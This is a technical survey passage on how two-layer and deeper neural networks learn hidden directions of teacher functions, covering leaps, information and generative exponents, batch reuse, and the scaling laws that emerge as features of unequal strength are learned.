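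The target z_1 + z_1z_2z_3 is not a merged staircase. The pull on w_2 is proportional to w_1w_3, and the pull on w_3 to w_1w_2. In the limit of large d, both weights start at zero, so both stay there. The exceptions among the coefficients come from symmetry. For example, z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_4 is a merged staircase, but it stays the same if we swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. In the large-d limit, w_1 then equals w_2 and w_3 equals w_4 in every unit. The student therefore gives z_1z_3 and z_2z_3 equal coefficients, although only z_1z_3 is in the target. Making the target's coefficients slightly unequal removes the problem.

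Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) introduced the leap in *SGD learning on neural networks* to cover the harder targets. For any ordering of the target's terms, some term adds the most new variables. The leap is the smallest that this maximum can be over all orderings. It is 1 for the staircase, 2 for z_1 + z_1z_2z_3, and 4 for the single product.

For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and a new variable counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial, so He_3(z_1) has leap 3. A variable introduced by an earlier term adds nothing to the leap, whatever the degree of its polynomial. For example, the target He_2(z_1) + He_2(z_2) + He_2(z_3) + He_3(z_1)He_8(z_3) has leap 2, although its last term has degree eleven. For a target with one direction, the leap equals the information exponent.

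The leap describes the hardest step in all of training, whereas the information exponent describes the error near a random start. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about d^(leap−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, and never fewer than about d.

### Four drops in the error

Their main simulation has 100 inputs of ±1 and a two-layer student with 300 sigmoid units, and it trains both layers at once with a constant learning rate. The target is

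z_1 + z_1z_2⋯z_5 + z_1z_2⋯z_9 + z_1z_2⋯z_14

The teacher's four terms depend on 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables and introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new ones, respectively. The student's error fell in four drops, with a long plateau before each of the last three. Abbe and colleagues match the times to learn these terms to d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, where d is the input dimension. For d = 100, these are 100, one million, one million and 100 million steps. Each term contributes one unit of variance, so a student that has learned only the first term still has three quarters of the variance left to explain.

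Each flat stretch is a saddle, where the gradient is close to zero because the student has fitted everything its current directions can express and the next term adds very little to the gradient. Once the student learns the missing variables, the error drops and it reaches the next saddle. Abbe and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

The pattern also appeared with deeper students and non-polynomial targets. Five-layer fully connected residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past the layer, were trained on a target made of products of tanh functions, first of two variables and then of five. The error fell in two steps, and afterwards the first layer's weights were concentrated on the five relevant inputs. In 500 dimensions, a network of this kind got stuck on a plateau when the target was He_3(z_1) but not when it was He_1(z_1) + He_3(z_1), because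 the linear term led the network to the direction that the cubic term also depends on.

A student that has found the teacher's directions may still have trouble fitting the target. On z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 with Gaussian inputs, a two-layer student with 1,000 units quickly aligned with the three relevant inputs but then struggled to fit the three terms. A deeper network fitted them faster. Abbe and colleagues leave the reason open, although a two-layer network can easily represent this target.

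### Plateaus of committee machines as leaps

The plateau of the erf committee machine fits the same scheme. Take two perpendicular teacher units, and let a and b be the input's components along the normalised sum and difference of their weight vectors. The linear component of the labels is proportional to a, so the student finds the sum direction first, with a leap of 1. The cubic component is

He_3((a + b)/√2) + He_3((a − b)/√2) = (1/√2)[He_3(a) + 3a(b² − 1)]

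The difference b first appears in the last term, with degree two, so the leap is 2. Growth from a small start is therefore exponential, and the search time is proportional to ln d. Saad and Solla found the same law for the plateau by linearising their equations around it.

The lowest degree in the teacher's activation does not always determine how many examples the student needs. Ren and Lee study teachers with M perpendicular units whose common activation has a quadratic component and a component of some higher degree L. The information exponent is 2, but the quadratic component alone reveals only the subspace spanned by the teacher's vectors, not the individual vectors. Without the quadratic component, online SGD needs about Md^(L−1) examples to find the individual vectors. Ren and Lee proved that with it, about dM^(L−1) are enough. For d = 1,000, M = 30 and L = 4, the quadratic component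 reduces the number of examples from about 30 billion to about 27 million.

The saving arises because the quadratic component acts first. It brings each student unit into the teacher's subspace, which raises the unit's typical overlap with a teacher unit from about 1/√d to about 1/√M. The ratios between a unit's overlaps with different teacher units barely change during this stage, because the quadratic component makes all the overlaps grow at the same rate. A student unit that starts slightly closer to one teacher unit than to the others therefore stays closer to it, and the component of degree L then amplifies the difference.

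### What a kernel method needs

A kernel method, such as a network in the lazy regime, cannot turn its features towards the remaining relevant inputs after it has found the first. Abbe and colleagues proved that any linear method of this kind needs on the order of d^D examples to learn a target of degree D when it does not know which inputs or directions are relevant. The lower-degree terms of a staircase therefore don't help such a method. The table shows how the number of examples needed scales with d, omitting logarithms. The entries for online SGD are proven rates where a theorem applies and conjectured rates otherwise.

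| Target | Leap | Online SGD | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_1z_2z_3z_4 | 4 | d³ | d⁴ |
| z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 | 2 | d | d⁴ |
| z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 | 1 | d | d⁴ |

For the single product, feature learning saves only one factor of d. It saves much more when the target's simpler terms guide the student to the harder ones. In the simulation with 14 relevant inputs out of 100, the fixed features of a kernel method have to cover all of the about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible products of 14 inputs. The student learned the target in on the order of 10⁸ steps.

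This comparison favors the student because the target depends on very few inputs. A kernel method is at much less of a disadvantage when the teacher is a ReLU committee machine.

### What is proved about leaps

The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth, both kinds of input and almost every target that depends on a few directions. The theorem that Abbe and colleagues proved in 2023 is much narrower. It applies to two-layer students with smooth activations and Gaussian inputs, and to targets whose terms are nested, so that each term is the previous one times new factors, with every leap at least 2. Training updates the incoming weights first, with a projection after each step to limit their size, and then the output weights. Under these conditions, the student aligns with all the relevant inputs in about d^(leap−1) steps. The proof that the student then also fits the target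 covers only sums of plain products.

In simulation, the student appeared to learn the smaller leaps in fewer steps than the theorem gives. With a constant learning rate, the largest leap D sets the step size at about d^(−D/2). Gradient flow needs a time of about d^((D′−2)/2) to learn a smaller leap D′, so that leap should take d^((D+D′)/2−1) steps, which matches the proof. For a leap of 4 in a target whose largest leap is 5, this is d^3.5, but the simulated student appeared to need only d³. Abbe and colleagues can prove the lower number if the learning rate changes during training and the leaps increase in size. They suspect that training both layers together controls the noise in some way that their proof does not capture.

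For Gaussian inputs, the choice of orthogonal axes used to write the target does not affect how the student learns, but it can change the leap as defined. For example, z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2 has leap 1. Written in terms of a = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and b = (z_1 − z_2)/√2, the same target is √2 a + (a² − b²)/2, which has leap 2 because b appears only as a square. Abbe and colleagues expect a version of the leap that does not depend on the axes to give the right answer in every case.

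Evidence for the conjecture also comes from algorithms that use the data only through noisy averages of the label times a function of the input. For inputs with ±1 coordinates, Abbe and colleagues proved that the computation such algorithms need grows as d to the power of the leap, which matches the conjectured computing time of online SGD. For Gaussian inputs, they proved a lower bound with only half that exponent.

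Bruna and Hsu describe work on gradient flow for general link functions, in which the leaps again determine how fast the student learns. The training had to be changed because a student with a fixed link function can get stuck when it has found the right subspace but mixed up the directions within it. Letting the student refit its link function much faster than it turns its directions prevents this.

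### A lower bound for ordinary SGD

These lower bounds concern algorithms that receive adversarial noise, or SGD with very small steps and weights of fixed length. The noise in ordinary SGD is neither adversarial nor independent of the weights, so ordinary SGD might do better. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, ruled this out for a broad class of students. For Gaussian inputs and bounded targets with information exponent k, they proved that plain online SGD needs at least about d^(k−1) examples, or at least about d if k is 1, before the loss changes noticeably. Their proof allows the weights to change length and the learning rate to be as large as about 1/√d. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, that is a thousand times larger than the step size in the earlier analysis.

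The proof compares training with a random walk. Every update to a unit's incoming weights is a multiple of the current input x. While the student has no overlap with the teacher, these multiples carry almost no information about t, so the weight vector drifts equally in all directions. Its length and its component along t both grow, but their ratio stays around 1/√d. The main technical work was to show that this comparison holds even though each multiple depends on the input and on all earlier steps, as long as rare, very large gradients do not dominate.

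For two-layer students, this condition holds for common activations such as ReLU, and the student can be much wider than d. For deeper networks, the theorem assumes the condition and also requires the first layer to be much narrower than the input. These results use the correlation loss −yŷ, which omits the part of the squared error that does not involve the labels. The bound depends only on the lowest degree in the target, so it limits how soon the student can leave the first plateau but not later leaps. For the four-drop target above, the bound is only about d examples.

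Barzilai and Shamir also give a target that is hard for a different reason. If y = sin(u·x) and u has length √d, the information exponent is 1, but the linear coefficient is exponentially small in d because the sine oscillates fast. They proved that a two-layer student of polynomial width makes no progress on this target in any polynomial number of steps, even if the student's own activation is a sine. The information exponent therefore predicts how hard a target is to learn only for link functions that stay fixed as d grows.

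### Inputs with unequal variances

All of these rates treat every input direction alike. In real data some directions vary much more than others, and the input dimension then overstates the difficulty. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, trained a single ReLU unit by plain SGD, again with a correlation loss, on Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Q, scaled so that the largest variance is 1. In their theorem, the sum of all the variances divided by the variance along the teacher's direction takes the place of d. For k ≥ 3, a little more than

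(sum of variances / variance along t) × m_0^(−2(k−2))

examples are enough for weak recovery, where m_0 is the starting correlation between the student's and the teacher's weighted sums. With equal variances this is d^(k−1) again.

Suppose that d = 1,000 and that the variance is 1 along the teacher's direction and 1/7 along every other direction. The variances then sum to about 144 instead of 1,000, and a typical m_0 is 0.08 instead of 0.03. For k = 3, the formula gives about 21,000 examples instead of a million. Braun and colleagues simulated this covariance with 40,000 examples and the link function z² − 1, which has exponent 2. The student started with a larger overlap and learned much faster than with equal variances.

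This works without adjustments only if the weights are free to change length. Alireza Mousavi-Hosseini and others had shown that training with w fixed at length one can fail on such inputs unless the algorithm uses an estimate of Q. Braun and colleagues proved that plain SGD needs no such estimate if the variance along the teacher's direction is comparable to the largest variance. Their theorem doesn't cover the case where the inputs hardly vary along the teacher's direction, and they expect that estimating Q first would work better in that case.

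## Large batches and repeated data

The sample counts for teachers with one or a few hidden directions apply when the student takes a small step on each example and then discards it. Ordinary training averages the gradient over a batch, which allows much larger steps, and reuses the same examples many times. Large batches reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples needed, while reusing examples can reduce the number needed because it lets the student use information in the labels that it cannot use in a single pass.

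### One large step

Take a student with K hidden units, incoming weight vectors of length about one, and random output weights a_i of typical size 1/√K. Its output starts near zero, so its error on each example is simply the label. One gradient step on the incoming weights, averaged over n examples, changes unit i by

Δw_i = η a_i · (1/n) Σ y g′(w_i·x) x

The slope g′ varies with the unit's response, but it has an average value c_1, which is the activation's first Hermite coefficient. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved that when n, d and K grow in proportion, the average slope accounts for nearly all of the step:

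Δw_i ≈ η a_i c_1 u, with u = (1/n) Σ y x

Every unit therefore moves along the same vector u, by an amount that depends on its output weight. For a teacher y = f(t·x), the average of yx is βt, where β is the first Hermite coefficient of f. The sampling noise in u has squared length E[y²]d/n, so u points roughly along the teacher if n is a few times d.

The shared movement stands out from the random initial weights only if the step is large enough. For K = d, let θ = ηc_1|u|. If θ is below 1, the leading singular vector of the weight matrix has no overlap with t in high dimensions. Above 1, its squared overlap is

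β²/(β² + E[y²]d/n) · (1 − 1/θ²)

This is the same kind of transition as the one for a linear teacher's modes in noisy data. With g(z) = erf(z/√2) for both networks and four examples per input dimension, the threshold is η = 2.8. At η = 5 the overlap is 0.74, and no larger constant η can raise it above 0.89. However, for d = K = 1,000 and η = 5, a typical unit's overlap with t rises only from about 0.03 to 0.06, and the teacher's direction is detectable only because all the units shift along the same line.

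Ba and colleagues then froze the incoming weights and fitted the output weights on fresh data by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With η of order one, the step always improved on random features, but the student could not beat the best linear function of the input. That function leaves 4.5% of the variance unexplained for an erf teacher and 27% for a ReLU teacher.

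With η of order √K, each unit gains a component κ_i t as large as its starting weights. Its response becomes g(κ_i z + ξ), where z = t·x and ξ is approximately standard Gaussian. Averaging over many units with the same κ removes ξ, and for this erf activation the average is erf(κz/2), which equals the teacher at κ = √2. Ba and colleagues proved that the error of an erf student with an erf teacher then falls in proportion to d/n. This match is specific to the erf pair, and they expect other pairs to need more than one step.

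### Targets without a linear component

If the teacher has no linear component, u contains only noise and the signal comes from a weaker term. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, studied this case for polynomial targets that depend on r directions. After they subtracted the best linear fit from the labels, the largest remaining part of a ReLU unit's gradient was proportional to Hw, where H is the target's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) averaged over inputs. For the target He_2(t·x), H is 2ttᵀ, so Hw = 2(t·w)t. This part of the gradient points along t for every unit, however small the unit's starting overlap with t.

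Learning the direction in one step requires a large batch. Since t·w is about 1/√d, the signal has length of order 1/√d, while the sampling noise has length of order √(d/n). The signal exceeds the noise when n is greater than about d², or a million examples for d = 1,000. Online SGD finds the same direction with about d ln d examples, or 7,000. In general, one step needs about d^k examples to learn a component of degree k.

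In the algorithm that Damian and colleagues analysed, weight decay cancels the old weights during the gradient step, so only the gradient remains. The units then lie almost entirely in the teacher's subspace, in random directions within it. Fitting the output weights becomes a random-feature problem in r dimensions instead of d. For a target of degree p, the algorithm needs about d²r + dr^p examples in total, compared with d^p for a kernel method. This result requires H to have rank r, so every direction in the teacher's subspace must appear in the quadratic part of the target.

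In an experiment with d = 10, the target was an equal mixture of He_2 and He_4 of one coordinate. The one-step student reached almost zero excess error, while random features and the tangent kernel fitted only the He_2 half. Damian and colleagues also pretrained the student on at least d² examples, then retrained only its output weights on a new target, He_3 of the same direction. The number of new examples the student needed to start learning this target did not grow with d.

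### One step compared with continued training

If training of the first layer stops after one step, that layer cannot adjust to the second. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) compared random features, one large step followed by training only the output weights, and online SGD on both layers. The student had 300 ReLU units, the teacher was tanh of the input's projection onto one direction in 300 dimensions, and training used 6,000 examples. The one-step student's error dropped steeply at first, but SGD ended with a lower error, and random features did worst.

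They also measured the cosine between the vector of the units' components along t and the vector of output weights. A large first step makes this cosine high, since Δw_i is proportional to a_i. The first layer then stayed frozen, so its overlap with the teacher could not decline, but the cosine declined gradually because the output weights kept changing. Under SGD, the two layers changed together and the cosine rose quickly.

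A drawback of SGD is that each example also moves every unit along the part of the input perpendicular to t. For a given input position along t, the units respond to the error in a partly predictable pattern, so they share these random movements. In a run with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units and 2,000 examples, the matrix of inner products between the units' perpendicular parts developed an eigenvalue of 63, while the initial noise band ended at 4. Such a spike depends on the teacher's labels but doesn't correspond to any teacher direction, and it adds variance to the student's output.

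When Demir and Doğan froze the perpendicular directions and trained everything else, test error was lower than with full SGD. Freezing also stopped the perpendicular parts from growing in length, so the comparison does not isolate the spikes as the cause of the difference. Freezing these directions requires knowledge of the teacher, so it is a diagnostic experiment and not a training method.

### Why a second step on the same batch is different

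Suppose the target is He_3(z) = z³ − 3z, with z = t·x, and the student is one unit with output weight a. In the first step, the average update towards t is proportional to E[yz], which is zero. The student's weights gain no overlap with the teacher beyond chance, so a second step on a fresh batch would not help either.

The first step does change how the student responds to the examples it used. Write h for the unit's weighted sum on one of them. If the step adds (ηa/d) y g′(h) x for each example in the batch, then h becomes

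h + ηa y g′(h) + noise

The middle term is the example's own contribution, which is of order one because |x|² is close to d. The noise comes from the other examples, each of which contributes about 1/√d. The unit's response on this batch now depends on the label, although its weight vector is still perpendicular to t.

In the second step, the push towards t is the average of y g′(h)z with the new value of h. Expanding g′ around the old value gives terms proportional to yz, y²z and y³z. The first averages to zero because y has no linear component in z, and the second because y² is even and z is odd. The third does not, because E[He_3(z)³ z] = 324. The second step therefore has the effect of training on a mixture of y, y² and y³, which has the linear component that y lacks.

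Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, tested whether reusing a batch helps a student with a single ReLU unit align with its teacher. They used d = 5,000 and three examples per dimension, and averaged over 32 runs. On a tanh target, the student aligned with the teacher whether or not it reused its batch. On He_3, it reached a clear overlap at the second step when it reused the batch and none when it got a fresh batch at every step, even though fresh batches gave it more examples in total. On He_4, it did not align with the teacher in either case.

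The theorem behind the He_3 result disproves a conjecture that Abbe and colleagues had made in 2023. They had proposed that reusing batches could lower the number of examples for a target of leap ℓ only to about d^(ℓ/2). For He_3 with d = 5,000, that is about 350,000 examples. Dandi and colleagues proved that a number proportional to d is enough, with two steps, for every direction v in the teacher's subspace where some polynomial F of the label gives

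E[F(y) v·x] ≠ 0

Their proof assumes a smooth activation with suitable derivatives, which excludes the ReLU of the experiment.

The condition also explains the failure on He_4. An even target gives the same label at z and −z, so F(y)z averages to zero for every F. Other symmetries have the same effect. For z_1z_2z_3, flipping the signs of z_1 and z_2 leaves the label unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with z_1. In a committee machine with two teacher units, exchanging the units reverses the difference between their directions but does not change the label. The student therefore stays on its plateau with or without repetition.

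The student fails to learn such targets only when it takes a fixed number of steps on a number of examples proportional to d. The square of He_4 has a quadratic component, since E[He_4(z)² He_2(z)] = 192. Squaring the labels therefore gives a target with information exponent 2, and the student's search takes a time that grows with ln d. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repetita Iuvant* that SGD weakly recovers every polynomial target from about d(ln d)² examples if it uses each example for two consecutive steps and then discards it.

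### The generative exponent and the generative leap

If training can transform the labels, the information exponent no longer measures a target's difficulty. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, replaced it with the generative exponent, the smallest k for which the average of He_k(z), given the label, is not always zero. They proved that this equals the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. For instance, if y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero at every z, so the information exponent is infinite. The average squared label is z², so the generative exponent is 2.

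Transforming the labels does not help with some targets. For z²e^(−z²), every label strictly between 0 and 1/e comes from two values of |z|, one below 1 and one above. The average of z² − 1 over these values, weighted by their probability given the label, is zero. The function is even, so odd polynomials in z also average to zero given the label. Its generative exponent is 4, the same as its information exponent.

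For a generative exponent k of at least 2, Damian and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that finds the direction t from about d^(k/2) examples. They also proved that algorithms cannot do better if they use the data only through noisy averages or if they compute low-degree polynomials of the data. When k exceeds 2, a fast algorithm therefore appears to need more than the roughly d examples that determine t in principle.

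Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, handle several hidden directions by applying the definition repeatedly. The exponent at each stage is the lowest degree at which a polynomial in the remaining coordinates has a nonzero average, given the label and the coordinates already found. The directions that this average reveals join those already found, and the procedure continues until it has found them all. The generative leap is the largest exponent across the stages. Unlike the leap as first defined, it does not depend on the choice of axes.

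The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and the rates for online SGD on the last two targets are conjectured.

| Target | Information exponent or leap | Generative exponent or leap | Online SGD | Best efficient algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| He_4(z) | 4 | 2 | d³ | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² |
| z_1z_2z_3 | 3 | 2 | d² | d |
| sign of z_1z_2z_3 | 3 | 3 | d² | d^1.5 |

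A parity takes only the values 1 and −1, so transforming it can do no more than shift and rescale it. Parities therefore remain hard when data are repeated. Every polynomial has a generative leap of at most 2.

### How large the first step must be

In the expansion above, the useful powers of the label are multiplied by powers of the learning rate, so a tiny step makes them negligible. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) calculates how large the learning rate must be for the label powers to help. Its simplest case takes two steps on one training example. The first changes only the output weight, from a to a + ηy g(h), where η is the learning rate for that step. The second changes the incoming weights by an amount proportional to y times the new output weight, so the update contains a term proportional to ηy².

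The square of He_3 has information exponent 2, so the student needs about d² or d/η² examples, whichever is smaller, up to logarithms. The two counts are equal at η = 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for d = 1,000. For that d, the student needs about a million examples at any η below this threshold, about 100,000 at η = 0.1, and only a small multiple of 1,000 at η = 1. In a simulation with d = 50, the number of examples needed was also flat at small η and then fell in proportion to 1/η². When both steps change the incoming weights, the power y^k enters with weight (ηd)^(k−1), so the first learning rate must be close to 1/d for the full benefit.

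It is unclear what this implies for gradient flow on a fixed dataset, which reuses the same data throughout training but in infinitesimal steps. According to Tsiolis and colleagues, its best known guarantees still depend on the information exponent. Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow to find the additional directions anyway, because each example's influence on its own response builds up over time. These views are compatible, since the known guarantees are upper bounds and may be loose.

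### Generic targets from about d examples

Weak recovery of some directions does not guarantee that the student can fit the target, which depends on all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer student can fit the whole target. Gradient descent first trains the incoming weights for T steps on one dataset, then the output weights on another. The test error tends to zero with d^(1+o(1)) examples and d^(2+o(1)) operations, which matches the theoretical minimum up to the o(1) in the exponents.

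The proof treats each unit as a vector that every step multiplies by the same matrix,

M = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y) x xᵀ

where ℓ(y) is the derivative of the loss at an output of zero. For squared loss, ℓ(y) is proportional to −y. M has sizeable eigenvalues along the teacher's directions, the largest scaled to 1 and the smallest to 1/κ, and noise eigenvalues of order √(d/n). Repeated multiplication shrinks the noise relative to the signal. A single step recovers the d² requirement of one-step training, while T steps need about d^(1+1/T)κ² examples.

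Too many steps are harmful because the strongest direction outgrows the others and every unit aligns with it. Zhang and colleagues show that this adds a requirement of about T²κ^(2T) d ln d examples for T steps. The best number of steps grows like √(ln d/ln κ). With constants set to one, κ = 2 and d = 1,000, the total requirement is about 4 million examples for one step, 570,000 for two, and 4 million for three. The near-optimal rate therefore describes very large d better than moderate d.

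The theorem covers polynomial targets whose directions all appear at once in the average of M, so it excludes targets where some directions appear only after others. It also requires tiny initial weights and an activation that is quadratic near zero. Changing the loss can help meet the first condition. For He_4(z_1) + He_4(z_2), the average of M under squared loss contains no signal. The Huber loss grows linearly for large errors, so it caps the influence of large labels. This effectively transforms the labels and restores a quadratic signal.

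### Long training on a fixed dataset

With repeated data, the current overlaps are no longer enough to predict the next step, because the student's response to an example depends on how that example changed the weights earlier. Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, tracks this dependence by replacing the n examples and d weight coordinates with one typical example and one typical coordinate, each following a random process.

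The student's response to the typical example has a Gaussian part, which sums up the influence of all the other examples, and a memory part, which comes from the example's own effect on the weights at earlier steps. The theory uses two tables to describe these parts. One holds the correlation between the weights at any two steps, and the other holds how much a small push at one step changes the weights at a later one. For one unit and 100 steps, each table has 100 rows and 100 columns, whereas online training requires only the current value of each overlap. The entries are averages over the typical processes, so one solves the equations step by step, using the averages up to each step to generate the next. In online training the memory part vanishes, and the equations involve only the overlaps.

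In this theory, which Dandi and colleagues used to prove their result, the first memory term reveals y² and y³ in the second step on the same batch. The theory becomes exact as d grows with n/d and the number of steps fixed. Zhang and colleagues point out that it cannot describe a student that starts at random on a target of generative exponent 2, because escaping the random start takes more steps as d grows.

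Memory of repeated examples also makes overfitting possible. If the gradient is an average over n examples, each example's label changes the student's response to that example at a rate of about |x|²/n, or d/n for inputs of dimension d. All the examples share the teacher's linear component, so it moves the weights at a rate that does not shrink with n. With 100 examples per input dimension, the student should learn that component roughly 100 times faster than it fits the noise in individual labels.

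In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Andrea Montanari and Pierfrancesco Urbani (2025) used dynamical mean-field theory and found that large networks learn the teacher's features early and overfit on a much slower time scale, provided that the initial weights are small enough. The test error first falls and later rises, and at very long times the network partly unlearns the features. Similarly, in the linear student with unequal input variances, the teacher signal appeared and later faded back into the noise. Their equations use a Gaussian approximation of the hidden units' nonlinearity, which agreed well with simulations of actual networks.

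## Teachers whose features differ in strength: abrupt learning and smooth loss curves

Committee machines, staircase targets and single-index targets all give loss curves with long flat stretches and sudden drops. But the loss of large networks usually falls smoothly, as a power of the number of examples, parameters or training steps. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. To reconcile the two, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns skills in discrete chunks, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, the many drops add up to a power law in the loss.

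That proposal assumes that a network learns its skills separately. Training does not guarantee this, because several teacher units can attract the same student unit, and student units affect one another through the shared error. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that the skills are still learned separately when the teacher has many units of unequal strength.

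### One teacher unit at a time

The networks are

teacher: y = Σ_p a_p g(t_p·x), with p running from 1 to M

student: ŷ = Σ_i |w_i|² g(w_i·x/|w_i|), with i running from 1 to K

The teacher's vectors t_p are orthonormal, and in the power-law case a_p is proportional to p^(−β). The squared length of each student unit's weight vector is also its output weight, so online SGD trains both layers at once. The student starts with tiny weights.

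Suppose that g is He_4, scaled to variance one. While a student unit's overlap m with a teacher unit of strength a is small, it follows the growth equation for information exponent 4, sped up by the factor a:

d(m²)/dt = 8a m⁴, so m²(t) = 1/(1/m_0² − 8at)

The formula diverges at T = 1/(8a m_0²). For a = 1, d = 1,000 and a starting overlap of 0.03, T is about 125, the same search time as for a target with one direction, and the overlap is still only about 0.1 after 90% of that time. The unit's squared length grows at the rate 4a m⁴, which is negligible until the unit has aligned. The squared length then grows from a millionth to one in only about 3.5 units of time. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops by a²/2 almost at once.

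Since T is inversely proportional to a, the student finds teacher unit p at a time proportional to p^β.

Once a student unit points along t_p with squared length a_p, it outputs exactly what teacher unit p contributes to the labels, so that contribution drops out of the error. The labels still pull the other student units towards t_p, but the student's own output pushes them away equally strongly, so they learn as if the teacher no longer had unit p. They can then align with weaker teacher units.

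The correlation loss −yŷ lacks this cancellation, so strong teacher units keep attracting student units after the student has learned them. In an earlier analysis, Kazusato Oko and others trained the first layer with that loss and needed a number of student units that grows as M to a power proportional to 1/a_M, where a_M is the weakest strength. Ren and colleagues need only about M log M student units.

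The order of learning also depends on the random initialization. For exponent 4, the student next learns the teacher unit with the largest product of strength and initial squared overlap with a free student unit. It can therefore learn a weaker teacher unit before a slightly stronger one. With enough student units, the best initial overlaps are similar for all teacher units, so the order depends mostly on strength.

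### Adding up the drops

For β = 1, the strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The student takes ten times as long to find the tenth unit as the first, and finding the pth unit reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/p². The table assumes d = 1,000, equal starting overlaps of 0.03 and a very large number of teacher units.

| Teacher units found | Time | Share of initial loss left | Share of the remaining loss that the latest drop removed |
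|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 39% | 61% |
| 2 | 250 | 24% | 39% |
| 10 | 1,250 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 12,500 | 0.6% | 1% |

The loss left after p drops is proportional to the sum of 1/q² over all q greater than p, which is about 1/p. Since p is proportional to the time t, the loss falls as 1/t. The early drops are easy to see, but the hundredth removes only 1% of the remaining loss, so on logarithmic axes the later steps blend into a straight line.

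For general β above 1/2, the sum of q^(−2β) beyond p is about p^(1−2β)/(2β − 1). The number of units found by time t is proportional to t^(1/β), which gives

loss ∝ t^((1−2β)/β)

The loss falls as t^(−0.75) for β = 0.8 and as t^(−1.5) for β = 2.

A student with K units can find only about K teacher units, up to logarithmic factors, so its loss levels off at about K^(1−2β). For β = 1, doubling the student's width halves this floor. Training compute is proportional to Kt, and for a fixed amount of compute it is best to stop at about the time the student reaches its floor. The loss then scales as compute to the power (1−2β)/(1+β). Ren and colleagues checked this for β = 0.8, where the predicted exponent is −1/3, with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 teacher units and students of several widths. The measured slope was slightly steeper than predicted, which they attribute to the teacher's finite number of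 units. These runs used the error averaged over all inputs, so they did not test the effect of sampling noise.

### From time to examples

With online SGD, the learning rate must be small enough for the signal from the weakest unit to be found to stand out from the noise. To find unit p, the rate must shrink in proportion to a_p, so the number of examples needed grows as p^(2β) rather than p^β. For β = 1, finding the tenth unit takes a hundred times as many examples as finding the first. If the learning rate is tuned to the number of examples n, the loss falls as n^((1−2β)/(2β)), or n^(−1/2) for β = 1.

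The same exponent appears when the student trains on a fixed dataset. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, studied targets with a fixed number of directions and even link functions that have a quadratic component. They proved that direction p becomes detectable at about p^(2β)d examples and that no method can improve on the resulting rate. A simple spectral method, which computes the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data, achieves this rate without being given the link functions or β. Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, proved that a similar cascade produces a power law for a target with several layers. In their simulations, the thresholds blurred at finite size.

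In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) calculated the lowest possible error when the labels are noisy and the teacher's width is proportional to d. Their calculation is not rigorous, but it agrees with simulations and gives the same exponent for β above 1/2. Once n is well above M^(2β)d, there is enough data to find every teacher unit. More data only sharpens the estimates, and the error falls as 1/n.

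They also trained students with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each weight's steps, on a teacher with 100 units, 200 inputs and β = 1. Students with about as many units as were recoverable roughly followed both power laws, although about 5% of the weakest units went unlearned even with a lot of data. Wider students did worse because they also fitted directions the data could not determine. The best width grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)), so for β = 1 it doubles when the number of examples quadruples.

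### What the proof assumes

Ren and colleagues assume noiseless labels, inputs with no preferred direction, and an even activation with information exponent above 2. Because the activation is even, the sign of a student unit's initial overlap with a teacher feature doesn't matter.

A high exponent helps a student unit align with a single teacher unit. For example, at d = 1,000, a student unit might start with the same overlap with two teacher units, of strengths 1 and 0.9. With exponent 4, its squared overlap with the weaker unit is still only about 0.01 when it aligns with the stronger one. With exponent 2, the overlaps grow exponentially and the squared overlap with the weaker unit is about 0.5 at that point, so the student unit would respond to a mixture of the two.

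The theorem also requires a very narrow teacher, with M at most d^c for some small constant c. Even with all constants set to one, its condition on d requires more than 10²⁴ input dimensions for ten teacher units. The simulation had half as many teacher units as inputs and still showed a power law, so this condition is probably needed only for this method of proof.

### Quadratic units

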